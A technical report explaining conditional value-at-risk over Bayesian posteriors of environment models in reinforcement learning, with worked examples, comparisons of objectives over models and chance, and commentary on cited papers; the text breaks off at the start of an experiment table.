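# Conditional value-at-risk over posterior distributions of environment models

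## Uncertain models and the average of the worst cases

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction of cases. The measure comes from finance. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) gave a practical method for choosing an investment portfolio with small average losses in the worst cases. In reinforcement learning and planning, CVaR is useful to an agent (a decision-maker, usually a program) that has learned about its environment from limited data. The agent does not know exactly which environment it is in, but has many candidate models, some more probable than others given the data. A plan that works under most of these models may do badly under a few. The agent can choose the plan with the best average outcome over all the models or over only the worst fraction of them. The second criterion is CVaR over the posterior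 distribution of environment models.

### Models, policies and returns

The standard description of a sequential decision problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state s₀, a horizon H at which the episode ends, a reward function R(s, a) and a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action.

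A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. It may depend on the whole history of states and actions so far, though the simplest policies depend only on the current state. An episode is one run of the policy from s₀ to the horizon, and the return G is the sum of the rewards in that episode.

*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) uses the example of an automated taxi service's navigation system, designed to keep journeys short. In an MDP for this problem, the states could be places on the map, the actions the roads out of each place, and the reward for each step minus the number of minutes it took. The return is then minus the total journey time in minutes.

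A model is one fully specified candidate for the environment, with every transition probability and reward filled in. Even within a single model the return varies from one episode to the next, because the transitions are random. The expected return of a policy in one given model is its model value:

V(π, M) = E[G | π, M].

### Model uncertainty and chance

The taxi faces two kinds of uncertainty. At the start of each day the system does not know the traffic conditions, and it learns which roads are busy as it drives. This is model uncertainty, which many papers call "epistemic uncertainty". Traffic lights and pedestrian crossings also make journey times vary, however much the system learns about the day's traffic. This is chance, or "aleatoric uncertainty". In Rigter and colleagues' example, the direct route through the city centre has the shortest expected journey time, but occasionally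 heavy traffic and a run of red lights coincide and the trip takes extremely long.

A Bayesian agent describes its model uncertainty with a probability distribution. Before any data this is the prior, P(M). After a history h of states and actions, Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior:

P(M | h) ∝ P(h | M) P(M).

A model gains probability if it made the observed history more likely than its rivals did, and loses probability otherwise.

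The Dirichlet distribution is a convenient prior for transition probabilities because updating it only requires counting outcomes. Suppose that when the taxi turns into a certain main road, it finds the traffic moving, slow or stopped, with unknown probabilities θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ that add up to 1. A Dirichlet distribution with counts (c₁, c₂, c₃) has a density proportional to θ₁^(c₁−1) · θ₂^(c₂−1) · θ₃^(c₃−1). The average probability of outcome i is cᵢ divided by the sum of the counts. Counts of (1, 1, 1) give every combination of the three probabilities the same density. If the taxi then takes the road four times and finds the traffic moving on three trips and slow on one, the probability of these observations for a given θ is proportional to θ₁³ · θ₂. Multiplying this by the prior density gives another Dirichlet density, with counts (4, 2, 1). The average probabilities change from 1/3 each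 to 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. A model of the whole map needs one such set of counts for every pair of state and action.

Those three averages leave out much of the posterior. The taxi met no standstill in four trips, but about 12% (0.7⁶) of the posterior probability still lies on models in which standstills occur on more than three trips in ten, down from 49% before the first trip. A policy that relies on the main road has a poor model value under those models, but a planner that considers only the average over models can still choose it if the road is fast enough under the others.

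### Value-at-risk and CVaR

A fixed policy has a value in every model, and every model has a posterior probability, so the policy's value is a random quantity V with its own distribution. V measures reward, so low values are bad. The definitions below also apply to the return of a single episode, which has a different distribution and tail.

The tail level α is the size of the worst fraction, a number above 0 and at most 1. Value-at-risk (VaR) at level α is the quantile that marks the edge of this fraction:

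VaR_α(V) = min{z : P(V ≤ z) ≥ α}.

CVaR at level α is the average of V over the worst fraction α of cases. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023) note in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* that it equals the ordinary mean at α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α approaches 0.

Take ten equally likely models in which some policy has the values

0, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10, 10.

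The mean is 6.5. At α = 0.2, the worst fraction is the two models with values 0 and 2, so VaR is 2 and CVaR is 1.

If the value in the worst model fell from 0 to −1000, VaR would still be 2, because the edge of the tail has not moved, but CVaR would drop to −499. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) illustrates a second defect of VaR with two risky bonds that never default together ("expected shortfall" is another name for CVaR, with the sign reversed). To put numbers on the example, suppose each bond loses 100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise loses nothing. At α = 0.05, the VaR of each bond is 0, because the probability of default is less than α. The pair loses 100 with probability 0.08, so its VaR is −100, which is worse than the sum of the separate VaRs. The CVaR of each bond is −80 and that of the pair is −100, which is better than the sum of −160. CVaR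 never rates a combination of risks as worse than the sum of its parts. This property (sub-additivity, when one counts losses) is part of what the finance literature means by a "coherent" measure of risk.

Conventions differ between papers. Rockafellar and Uryasev work with losses, so their bad tail is the upper one, and their level β is the probability outside that tail. Their usual choices of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 correspond to α = 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01. Several other papers also write 1 − α where this report writes α. All results below use rewards, and α is the size of the worst fraction, so a smaller α always means more caution.

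### Three forms of the same number

"The average within the worst fraction" is clear enough for ten models and α = 0.2. Three exact formulas are useful for general distributions and for optimisation. The tutorial *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Rockafellar, 2007) contains all three.

The first is the average of the lower quantiles:

CVaR_α(V) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_γ(V) dγ.

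Here γ ranges from 0 to α. In the ten-model example, the quantile is 0 for γ up to 0.1 and 2 for γ between 0.1 and 0.2. The integral is 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and dividing it by α = 0.2 gives a CVaR of 1.

The second form, from Rockafellar and Uryasev, replaces the quantiles with a maximisation over a threshold x:

CVaR_α(V) = max over x of { x − E[(x − V)⁺]/α },

where (x − V)⁺ is the shortfall of V below x, or zero if V is above x. To see why it works, raise x slightly. The first term grows at rate 1. The expected shortfall grows at a rate equal to the probability that V lies below x, and the formula divides this by α. The expression therefore rises while less than a fraction α of the probability lies below x and falls once more than α does. It peaks at the edge of the tail, which is VaR. With x at that point and exactly α of the probability at or below it, the x terms cancel and what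 remains is the average of V within the tail.

The following values are for the ten models. The column for α = 0.25 belongs to a case worked out further down.

| Threshold x | Expected shortfall E[(x − V)⁺] | x − E[(x − V)⁺]/α at α = 0.2 | The same at α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 2.0 | −2 | 0 |

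At α = 0.2 the maximum is still 1, and every threshold from 2 to 5 attains it. This range reflects an ambiguity in VaR. Exactly 20% of the probability lies at or below 2, and no model has a value between 2 and 5, so any number in that gap separates the worst fifth from the rest. VaR is 2 under the definition above and 5 under Acerbi and Tasche's, which uses the upper end of the gap, but CVaR is 1 under both. As more models are drawn from this posterior, the sample quantile at 0.2 does not converge, because it returns infinitely often both to 2 or less and to 5 or more. The average of the lowest fifth of the draws does converge, to 1.

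For an agent that has to choose a policy, the attraction of the threshold form is that it removes a circularity. Which models belong to the worst fraction depends on the policy, so a direct approach would have to recompute the quantile for every policy it tries. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that one can instead maximise over the decision and the threshold together:

max over π of CVaR_α(V(π)) = max over π and x of { x − E[(x − V(π))⁺]/α }.

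Maximising the joint formula over policies and thresholds gives a policy with the highest CVaR and, typically, its VaR. In the portfolio problem, the return is linear in the holdings, and with sampled scenarios the optimisation becomes a linear programme. A policy's value under a model is rarely such a simple function of the policy, so a planner can use the joint formula but usually has no guarantee that a local optimum is global.

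The third form makes no mention of a tail. It is the worst expected value over a set of altered probabilities:

CVaR_α(V) = min over ξ of E[ξV], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1.

The weight ξ multiplies the probability of each outcome. The two conditions say that no outcome may become more than 1/α times as likely as before and that the new probabilities must still add up to 1. The lowest expectation comes from moving as much probability as the cap allows onto the worst outcome, then onto the next worst, until none is left to place. At α = 0.2 the cap is 5, so each of the ten models can go from a probability of 0.1 to at most 0.5. The two worst models take 0.5 each, the other eight get nothing, and the expectation is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. (A reader who checks this against Rockafellar's tutorial will find the cap printed as 1/α there too. His α is the probability outside the tail, and his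 own threshold formula implies a cap of 1/(1 − α).)

The third form shows that an agent that maximises the CVaR of its model value also acts as if its posterior might understate the probability of any model by up to a factor of 1/α, and prepares for the most harmful error within that limit.

### When the edge of the tail falls inside a model

At α = 0.2 the worst fraction held exactly two models. At α = 0.25 it should hold two and a half. The quantile is now 5, since 20% of the probability lies at or below 2 and 30% at or below 5. The models with values 0 and 2 belong to the tail entirely, with probability 0.1 each, and the model with value 5 belongs to it with only half of its probability. CVaR is

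(0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.05 × 5) / 0.25 = 1.8.

Rockafellar calls this splitting the probability atom, where an atom is a single value with positive probability. The other two forms make the same split without a special rule. In the table, the column for α = 0.25 peaks at 1.8 when x = 5. In the reweighting, the cap is 4, so the models with values 0 and 2 rise to a probability of 0.4 each. That leaves 0.2 for the model with value 5, and the reweighted average is again 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8.

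A common shortcut defines CVaR as the mean of all outcomes at or below VaR. This is correct for a continuous distribution, but here it would average 0, 2 and 5 to get 2.33, which is the mean of the worst 30%, not the worst 25%. The shortcut's result also jumps from 1 at α = 0.20 to 2.33 at α = 0.21, where the true CVaR is about 1.19. As Acerbi and Tasche pointed out, the shortcut also brings back the problem with the two bonds. Each bond's VaR at 0.05 is 0 and no outcome is above 0, so the shortcut averages every outcome and gives −4. For the pair, it gives −100.

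Rockafellar and Uryasev's original paper excluded such cases by assuming distributions without jumps. Their sequel, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), also covers discrete distributions, and Acerbi and Tasche independently proved that the split average and the threshold formula always agree. Planners need the general version because sampling models from a posterior over transition probabilities produces a discrete distribution, even if the posterior is smooth. If a program draws 50 models, each is an atom of probability 0.02, and at α = 0.05 the edge of the tail falls halfway through the third-worst model.

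## Three different tails: over models, over chance, over both

CVaR applies to any random quantity. So far that quantity has been a policy's model value, but much of the work on cautious reinforcement learning uses the return, either in one model or across all of them. The formula is the same for each version, but the tail contains different things, so an agent that maximises CVaR may choose a different policy depending on the version it uses.

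### What each objective puts in the tail

CVaR over models, objective (a), averages out chance within each model and then takes the worst fraction of the models:

(a) CVaR_α(V(π, M)), where M follows the posterior P(M | h).

CVaR over chance, objective (b), concerns a single model and takes the worst fraction of the episodes in it:

(b) CVaR_α(G | π, M), where M is fixed.

CVaR over both, objective (c), pools the two sources of uncertainty. Draw a model from the posterior, run one episode in it and record the return. Many repetitions of this give one distribution of returns, and the objective is the CVaR of that distribution:

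(c) CVaR_α(G | π), where M follows the posterior and G then follows from M and chance.

If the posterior has shrunk to one model, (a) is the ordinary expected return and (c) equals (b). If the return in each model is certain, (a) equals (c).

*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) studies objective (a) with any risk measure in place of CVaR. It calls this an "ambiguity-averse" MDP, and calls the general form of (b) a "risk-averse" MDP. Members of the (a) family are also called percentile optimisation, soft-robustness and Bayes risk-aversion. The EPOpt algorithm trains a policy on the worst of a set of sampled simulators. Its stated objective is (a), but in practice it ranks single episodes, which brings it closer to (c).

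"CVaR reinforcement learning" usually means objective (b). Wang, Kallus and Sun use this objective: the model is initially unknown to their agent, but the target is the tail of the return in the one true model. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same distinction between two research traditions that both use distributions. Distributional reinforcement learning describes how returns vary by chance, while Bayesian reinforcement learning describes the agent's uncertainty about a policy's expected return.

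Rigter and colleagues optimise objective (c) with a planner explained in a later section. A related paper, *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (Bongole and Zamani, 2026), applies CVaR to regret, the reward a learner forgoes over many episodes by not knowing the best policy. The tail covers both the draw of the model from a prior and the randomness during learning, and Bongole and Zamani seek guarantees that hold under the least favourable prior.

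### Two policies in opposite order

Suppose that two models are equally likely. Policy A returns 4 in one model and 6 in the other, for certain. Policy B returns 0 or 11 on a coin flip in both. At α = 0.5 the objectives have these values:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 5 | 5.5 |
| CVaR over models (a) | 4 | 5.5 |
| CVaR over chance (b), first model | 4 | 0 |
| CVaR over chance (b), second model | 6 | 0 |
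| CVaR over both (c) | 4 | 0 |

At α = 0.5, CVaR over models ranks B above A. B's coin flip averages 5.5 in either model, so B has no risk by this measure. CVaR over both ranks A above B because the worst half of B's episodes return nothing. The first ranking holds at every tail level, and the second holds at every level below 0.9.

Which ranking is more sensible depends partly on how often the policy will run. Suppose the agent runs one policy for several episodes in the same unknown environment and cares about its average return per episode. For A, the worst half of cases still averages 4, since in one of the models every episode returns 4. For B, good and bad flips partly cancel, so the worst half averages 2.75 over two episodes and about 4.15 over ten, and it approaches 5.5 as the number of episodes grows. From ten episodes on, CVaR over both, applied to the average return, ranks B above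 A, as CVaR over models does. Objective (a) is therefore a natural choice for a policy that will run many times and whose owner cares only about the total. The operator of the automated taxi might still prefer (c), because each passenger has only one journey.

### Why CVaR over both is never the higher number

For any fixed policy and tail level, (c) is at most equal to (a). The threshold form of CVaR gives a short proof. Take any threshold x. The shortfall (x − G)⁺ is a convex function of the return, and the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average (Jensen's inequality). Within a model M the average return is V(π, M), so

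E[(x − G)⁺ | M] ≥ (x − V(π, M))⁺.

Averaging both sides over the posterior gives

E[(x − G)⁺] ≥ E[(x − V(π, M))⁺].

A larger expected shortfall lowers the threshold formula, so for every x

x − E[(x − G)⁺]/α ≤ x − E[(x − V(π, M))⁺]/α.

Over all thresholds, the maximum of the left side is (c) and the maximum of the right side is (a), so (c) ≤ (a). For policy B and x = 5.5, the model value never falls short of x, but the return falls short by 5.5 half of the time, so the left side is 0 and the right side is 5.5.

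The reweighting form leads to the same result. CVaR over models is the lowest expectation reachable by making whole models up to 1/α times as likely. CVaR over both also allows changes to the probabilities of chance events within a model, so its minimum cannot be higher. Rigter and colleagues show that the factors for the two kinds of change multiply, and that their product can be at most 1/α. Suppose that the taxi's journey takes 20 minutes unless heavy traffic and a run of red lights coincide, in which case it takes 60. Heavy traffic has a probability of one half, and so does the run of red lights. At α = 0.25, the limit is 4. Doubling both probabilities reaches that limit and makes the 60-minute journey certain, so CVaR over both is −60. CVaR over models can make heavy traffic certain but leaves the probability of red lights at one half, so it is −40.

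There is also a limit to how far apart the two can be. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the property that the two bonds illustrated: the CVaR of a sum is at least the sum of the CVaRs. The return is the sum of the model value and a deviation due to chance, G − V(π, M), and therefore

(a) + CVaR_α(G − V(π, M)) ≤ (c) ≤ (a).

In the taxi example, the deviation is 20 minutes either way in heavy traffic and zero otherwise. Its CVaR at 0.25 is −20, which accounts for the entire gap. If the environment has little randomness, the two objectives give almost the same value, except at very small α, where rare deviations make up the tail.

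### "Bayesian epistemic CVaR"

*Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) favours caution about the model over caution about chance, because in applications such as autonomous driving the system is nearly deterministic and most of the uncertainty comes from missing information. Under that premise, (a) loses little compared with (c), but the argument fails when chance has a large effect, as it does for policy B.

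Most of their paper uses a utility function U instead of a tail. If U is concave, a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps, and an agent that maximises expected utility avoids risk. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis distinguish two objectives:

E[U(G)] and E[U(V(π, M))].

The first objective applies U to the return, and the second applies it to the model value. A utility of the return penalises spread from any source, so the first objective corresponds to CVaR over both chance and models, and the paper's description of it as sensitive only to chance is not quite right. For example, policy A has no chance in either model, yet with U(x) = √x its expected utility is about 2.225, while a certain return of 5 would give 2.236. An objective sensitive to chance alone would have to measure the risk within each model and then take the plain average over models.

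The same paper then defines "Bayesian epistemic CVaR", which in the notation used here is

E[V(π, M) | V(π, M) ≤ VaR_α(V(π, M))].

This is objective (a), in the shortcut version that is exact only for continuous distributions. The tail holds the models in which the policy performs worst. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis summarise the objective as maximising performance in the "least likely" models, reasoning that an agent should be careful about what it is most uncertain of. These are different sets of models. Suppose a policy has value 10 in a model of probability 0.1, value 2 in a model of probability 0.4 and value 6 in a model of probability 0.5. At α = 0.1, the least likely tenth is the model in which the policy does best. The worst tenth lies inside the model with value 2, so CVaR is 2. For a continuous posterior, "least likely" has no fixed meaning, because the ranking of densities depends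 on how the model is parametrised.

The paper's other formulas also contain slips. It defines VaR as the smallest z for which models with a value of at least z have probability α or more. Every sufficiently low z satisfies this condition, so there is no smallest one. The final integral runs over the models at or above VaR and omits the division by α. Only the conditional expectation matches the usual meaning of CVaR.

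The experimental evidence for the CVaR objective is thin. On an option-pricing task, Eriksson and Dimitrakakis trained policies with this objective and with an exponential utility, which is more cautious the further its parameter β is below zero. They judged the CVaR policy and the policy with β = −0.001 overly cautious, while those with β = −0.01 and −0.1 behaved much like an ordinary risk-neutral learner. In theory, the policy with β = −0.001 should be the closest to risk-neutral, so noise in the training probably affected the comparison.

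### The percentile criterion

An older way of being careful about models keeps the quantile and drops the average beyond it. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, choose the policy with the best guaranteed level y:

maximise y over π and y, subject to P(V(π, M) ≥ y) ≥ 1 − α.

*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2023) points out that this is the same as maximising the VaR of the model value. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) takes the same approach for uncertain costs and transitions, and looks for a stationary policy, which follows the same rule at every visit to a state. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) warns that VaR usually refers to chance, so readers have to check which uncertainty it measures.

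The criterion is appealing because y is easy to interpret. Given the posterior, the policy's true expected return is at least y with probability 1 − α. But like any VaR, y does not depend on how bad the remaining models are. In an example with twenty equally likely models and α = 0.1, policy C has value 10 in nineteen models and −200 in the last, while policy D has value 9 in nineteen and 8 in the last. The worst tenth contains two models, and the higher of their two values is 10 for C and 9 for D, so the percentile criterion selects C. CVaR averages the two values, which gives (−200 + 10)/2 = −95 for C and (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5 for D, so it selects D. This gives up one unit of value in nineteen models to avoid the loss of 200 in the last. CVaR also provides the same kind of guarantee, because it is never above VaR, so the model value of D is at least 8.5 with a probability of at least 90%.

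Neither criterion is easy to optimise. Delage and Mannor found some forms of the percentile problem efficiently solvable and others highly intractable. The problem is NP-hard under general parameter uncertainty, so no efficient exact method exists unless P = NP. Delage and Mannor instead maximise a simpler function that approximates the average over models. According to *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, the result falls short of the best percentile by order 1/√(αN), where N is the number of observations for the least-tried state-action pair. Benyamine and colleagues list the complexity of the CVaR version as unknown. Its special case α = 1, the plain average over a fixed set of models, is already NP-hard.

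A common approximation is to build a set that contains the true model with high probability and plan for the worst model in it. Lobo and colleagues show with a small example that this can be far too cautious. A single action leads to one of three end states, with rewards 0.25, 0.25 and −1, and the posterior over the three probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution with counts (10, 10, 1). At α = 0.2, the worst model in the set has a value of 0.025, while they report a VaR of 0.17 (an exact calculation gives about 0.15). The mean value is 0.19, and the CVaR over models is about 0.10, still well above the worst model's value.

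The CVaR over both is about −0.05. It depends only on the average probability of the bad outcome, 1/21, and would be the same if the agent knew that probability exactly. In a one-step problem, ignorance and chance therefore have the same effect on objective (c). Over several steps their effects differ, because the same unknown model governs every step and a bad model makes bad outcomes cluster.

### One risk measure for chance and another for the model

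Han, He and Liu (2025), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, keep the two sources apart by using two risk measures. An inner measure ρ summarises chance within each model, and an outer measure β summarises the results over models. For a one-step problem, in terms of rewards, the objective is

β over M of [ ρ(G | π, M) ].

Different choices of β and ρ recover the earlier objectives:

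| Outer measure (model) | Inner measure (chance) | Result in a one-step problem |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | Expected return over the posterior |
| None, as the model is known | Mean | Ordinary expected return |
| CVaR | Mean | CVaR over models (a) |
| None, as the model is known | CVaR | CVaR over chance (b) |
| Mean | CVaR | Average of (b) over the models |
| CVaR | CVaR | Caution about both, with separate tail levels |

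CVaR over both (c) pools the two sources before taking the tail, so it is not a two-layer CVaR. In the reweighting form, an outer CVaR at level α₁ can multiply the probability of a model by at most 1/α₁, and an inner CVaR at level α₂ can multiply the probability of a chance outcome by at most 1/α₂. The combined factor never exceeds 1/(α₁α₂), so (c) at level α₁α₂ allows every reweighting that the two layers allow. Pooled CVaR at α is therefore no higher than any two-layer CVaR whose levels multiply to α. The inequality (c) ≤ (a) is the case α₁ = α and α₂ = 1.

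Han and colleagues motivate the separation with a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but does not know the income distribution. Suppose two distributions are equally likely. In the first, the poorest 5% earn 10, the next 5% earn 14, and everyone else earns at least 20. In the second, everyone earns at least 20. The pooled CVaR at 0.05 is 12, the average income of the poorest tenth of the first population, which is not the poorest 5% of either population. The two-layer version, with an inner level of 0.05 and an outer level of 0.5, takes the poorest 5% in the worse distribution and gives 10. For a question about a whole population, the two-layer version is clearly the better description. It is less obviously better for an agent that faces a single episode and receives only one return, and it requires two tail levels instead of one.

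In problems with several steps, Han and colleagues apply both measures again at every step:

β(ρ(R₀ + δ β(ρ(R₁ + δ β(ρ(R₂ + …)))))),

where R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards and δ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This is a nested criterion, and the equivalences in the table no longer hold in general. An outer CVaR with an inner mean becomes the Bayesian risk MDP, the subject of a later section, and not objective (a). Caution about chance also makes the value more sensitive to errors in the model. Their bound on the difference between the value under the posterior and the value under the true model is 2/α times as large for an inner CVaR as for an inner mean, or 40 times at α = 0.05.

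An example from Benyamine and colleagues shows that the nested form differs from the static one even without risk aversion. An agent earns a reward of 1 in each step and continues with an unknown probability X, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each reward counts half as much as the one before. For a given X the value is 1/(1 − X/2), and its average over X is about 1.386. The nested formula with two means gives 1.333, because it uses the average continuation probability of one half at every step. An agent that is still running after several steps has evidence that X is high, but the nested formula does not use it.

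The nested form is nevertheless attractive because it permits dynamic programming, the standard way of solving a known MDP. Dynamic programming uses a Bellman equation to calculate a state's value from the immediate reward and the values of the states that may follow. Benyamine and colleagues asked which risk measures over models satisfy such an equation in general when values depend only on the state. They considered measures that depend only on the distribution of values across models and never fall when the value rises in every model. If the model stays fixed throughout the episode, only the worst case and the best case satisfy one. If a new model is drawn at every step, the mean also does. CVaR at levels between 0 and 1 fails in both settings, so a planner for objective (a) must add information to the state or search for a good policy directly, for example by gradient ascent.

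## The tail level as a dial between Bayesian and worst-case behaviour

The tail level α sets how cautious the agent is. At α = 1 it plans for the average over its models, and at α near 0 it plans for the worst of them. In between, the best policy can be one that neither an ordinary Bayesian agent nor a worst-case planner would choose. The tail here is over models (objective (a)) unless otherwise stated.

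### The two ends

The reweighting form of CVaR gives both ends. It multiplies the posterior probability of each model by a weight ξ, which can be at most 1/α and must average 1 over the posterior. At α = 1 no weight can exceed 1, so the weights average 1 only if every one of them equals 1. The posterior stays as it is, and CVaR is the posterior mean:

CVaR₁(V(π, M)) = E[V(π, M)].

A smaller α raises the cap and lets more probability move to the models in which the policy does badly. Suppose the worst of these has posterior probability p. Once α is p or less, the cap is at least 1/p, which is enough to raise that model's probability to 1. CVaR then equals the policy's value in its worst model, and lowering α further has no effect. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) gives the same two limits for costs, where the worst case is the highest cost.

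At the lower end of the tail level, the sizes of the posterior probabilities stop mattering, so a model with a probability of one in a million counts as much as the most probable one. The agent picks the policy with the highest minimum value across all models that the posterior does not rule out, which is worst-case planning over those models.

With a continuous posterior no single model has positive probability, so CVaR only approaches the worst case as α shrinks, and it may do so very slowly. Take again the action with rewards 0.25, 0.25 and −1 and a Dirichlet posterior with counts (10, 10, 1). In the worst model the bad outcome is certain and the value is −1. The unknown probability of the bad outcome exceeds t with posterior probability (1 − t)²⁰, and averaging over the tail gives

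CVaR_α = −1 + (25/21) · α^(1/20).

This value is 0.19 at α = 1, 0.10 at α = 0.2, −0.05 at α = 0.01 and still only −0.40 at α = 10⁻⁶. With a posterior like this one, planning at any ordinary tail level is far from worst-case planning.

### A policy that only the middle selects

Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.1 to a bad model and 0.9 to a good one, and can choose between a risky policy R, a hedging policy H and a cautious policy C.

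| Policy | Value in good model | Value in bad model | α = 1 (mean) | α = 0.5 | α = 0.2 | α ≤ 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 10 | −20 | 7 | 4 | −5 | −20 |
| H | 7 | −1 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 3 | −1 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

For α of 0.1 or more, the tail contains the whole bad model and fills up with the good one. For R this gives (0.1 × (−20) + (α − 0.1) × 10)/α, and the same calculation works for H:

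R: 10 − 3/α  H: 7 − 0.8/α  C: 4.

R and H are equal at α = 2.2/3, or about 0.733, and H and C are equal at α = 0.8/3, or about 0.267. R, which a Bayesian agent would choose, is therefore the best policy above 0.733. H is best between 0.267 and 0.733, and C, which a worst-case planner would choose, is best below 0.267. Tossing a coin to choose between R and C would not match H, because it has a value of 7 in the good model and −8 in the bad one, while H has 7 and −1.

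With only two models, a cautious agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent who believes the bad model has probability p/α, capped at 1, instead of p. R is best when this inflated probability is below 0.136, H when it is between 0.136 and 0.375, and C when it is above 0.375. At α = 0.2, the agent acts as if the two models were equally likely.

The inflated probability also explains why an agent's behaviour can change while α stays fixed. Suppose the agent makes an observation that is 11 times as probable under the good model as under the bad one. The odds on the bad model fall from 1:9 to 1:99, so its probability falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Both switch points fall tenfold, to about 0.073 and 0.027. An agent with α = 0.2 chose C before the observation and now chooses R, which has a CVaR of 8.5 against 6.6 for H. The agent has become bolder at the same α because the data have made the bad model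 less probable. An operator who still wants the agent to choose C must lower α below 0.027. A later section explains a theorem on how this caution fades in Bayesian risk MDPs.

Data can also raise the probability of the bad model. If it reaches 0.3, R is not the best policy at any tail level. Even the Bayesian agent then prefers H (mean 4.6) to C (mean 4) and R (mean 1).

In some problems, a planner hedges by choosing at random between actions. Suppose two models are equally likely, one action returns 10 in the first and 0 in the second, and another action does the reverse. At α = 0.5, each action has a CVaR of 0. A coin toss between them has a model value of 5 in both models, so its CVaR is 5. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a planner of this kind may need to randomise to reach the best attainable result. The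 coin toss helps only because objective (a) averages over chance. Under CVaR over both models and chance, its CVaR is also 0, because half of the episodes still return 0.

### Normally distributed model values

With many models, the distribution of a policy's value is sometimes close to a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. CVaR then has a simple formula. Let φ be the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative distribution function. The quantile at level γ is m + s·Φ⁻¹(γ), and CVaR is the average of the quantiles from 0 to α:

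CVaR_α = m + (s/α) ∫₀^α Φ⁻¹(γ) dγ.

Substituting γ = Φ(z) turns the integral into the integral of z·φ(z) from −∞ to Φ⁻¹(α). The derivative of φ(z) is −z·φ(z), so this equals −φ(Φ⁻¹(α)), and

CVaR_α = m − s·φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α.

The agent subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean, and the multiple depends only on α. The last two columns give the formula's value for policy X, with mean 10 and standard deviation 4, and policy Y, with mean 8 and standard deviation 2.

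| Tail level α | Multiplier of s | CVaR of X | CVaR of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 0.05 | 2.06 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | −0.7 | 2.7 |

Y overtakes X where the multiplier reaches 1, at α of about 0.38. The multiplier rises by 1.40 as α falls from 1 to 0.2, but by only another 1.27 as α falls from 0.2 to 0.01. For very small α it grows roughly like √(2 log(1/α)), slowly but without bound. A normal distribution has no worst value, so the criterion breaks down as α approaches 0, because the CVaR of every policy with any spread goes to minus infinity.

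Some papers, including *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, use α for the probability outside the tail. If a reader mistakes an α of 0.9 in one of these papers for the size of the tail, the multiplier in the table is 0.20 instead of 1.75, and an agent that should be cautious is almost risk-neutral.

The exponential utility that Eriksson and Dimitrakakis use also ranges from Bayesian to worst-case behaviour. Their objective is (1/β) log E[exp(β·V)], which equals m + βs²/2 if V is normal with mean m and standard deviation s. A negative β therefore penalises the variance, while CVaR penalises the standard deviation. If data halve the standard deviation, the CVaR penalty halves and the exponential one falls to a quarter. The parameter β also depends on the units of reward. If rewards are counted in cents instead of dollars, β has to be divided by 100 to keep the same preferences,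 but α stays the same.

Bongole, Zamani and colleagues studied how α affects the CVaR of regret over both models and chance, under the least favourable prior. For small α, their lower bound on the best achievable value grows with the square root of log(1/α), and their upper bound grows with log(1/α).

The lower bound comes from a simple family of problems. One of several first actions leads to a good state with probability 1/2 + ε, the others do so with probability 1/2, and the learner has to find the better one. A larger ε makes each wrong choice worse but the better action quicker to find. With a smaller α, ε can be larger while the learner still has probability α of favouring the wrong actions at least half of the time. With six actions, 11 steps per episode and 10,000 episodes, the bound is about 897 at α = 0.01 and 1,399 at α = 0.0001, so making the tail a hundred times smaller raises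 it by only 56%. It is still an open problem which of the two growth rates is correct.

### The trade-off in experiments

Rigter and colleagues ran their planner at three tail levels on a navigation task. A car crosses a road network with four types of road, each with an unknown distribution of travel times. It receives a reward of 80 for arriving, minus the time taken. They drew a new true model from the prior for each of 2,000 episodes, so their tail reflects both uncertainty about the model and random travel times, as in objective (c).

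| Level the planner maximised | Mean return | Average of worst 20% | Average of worst 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
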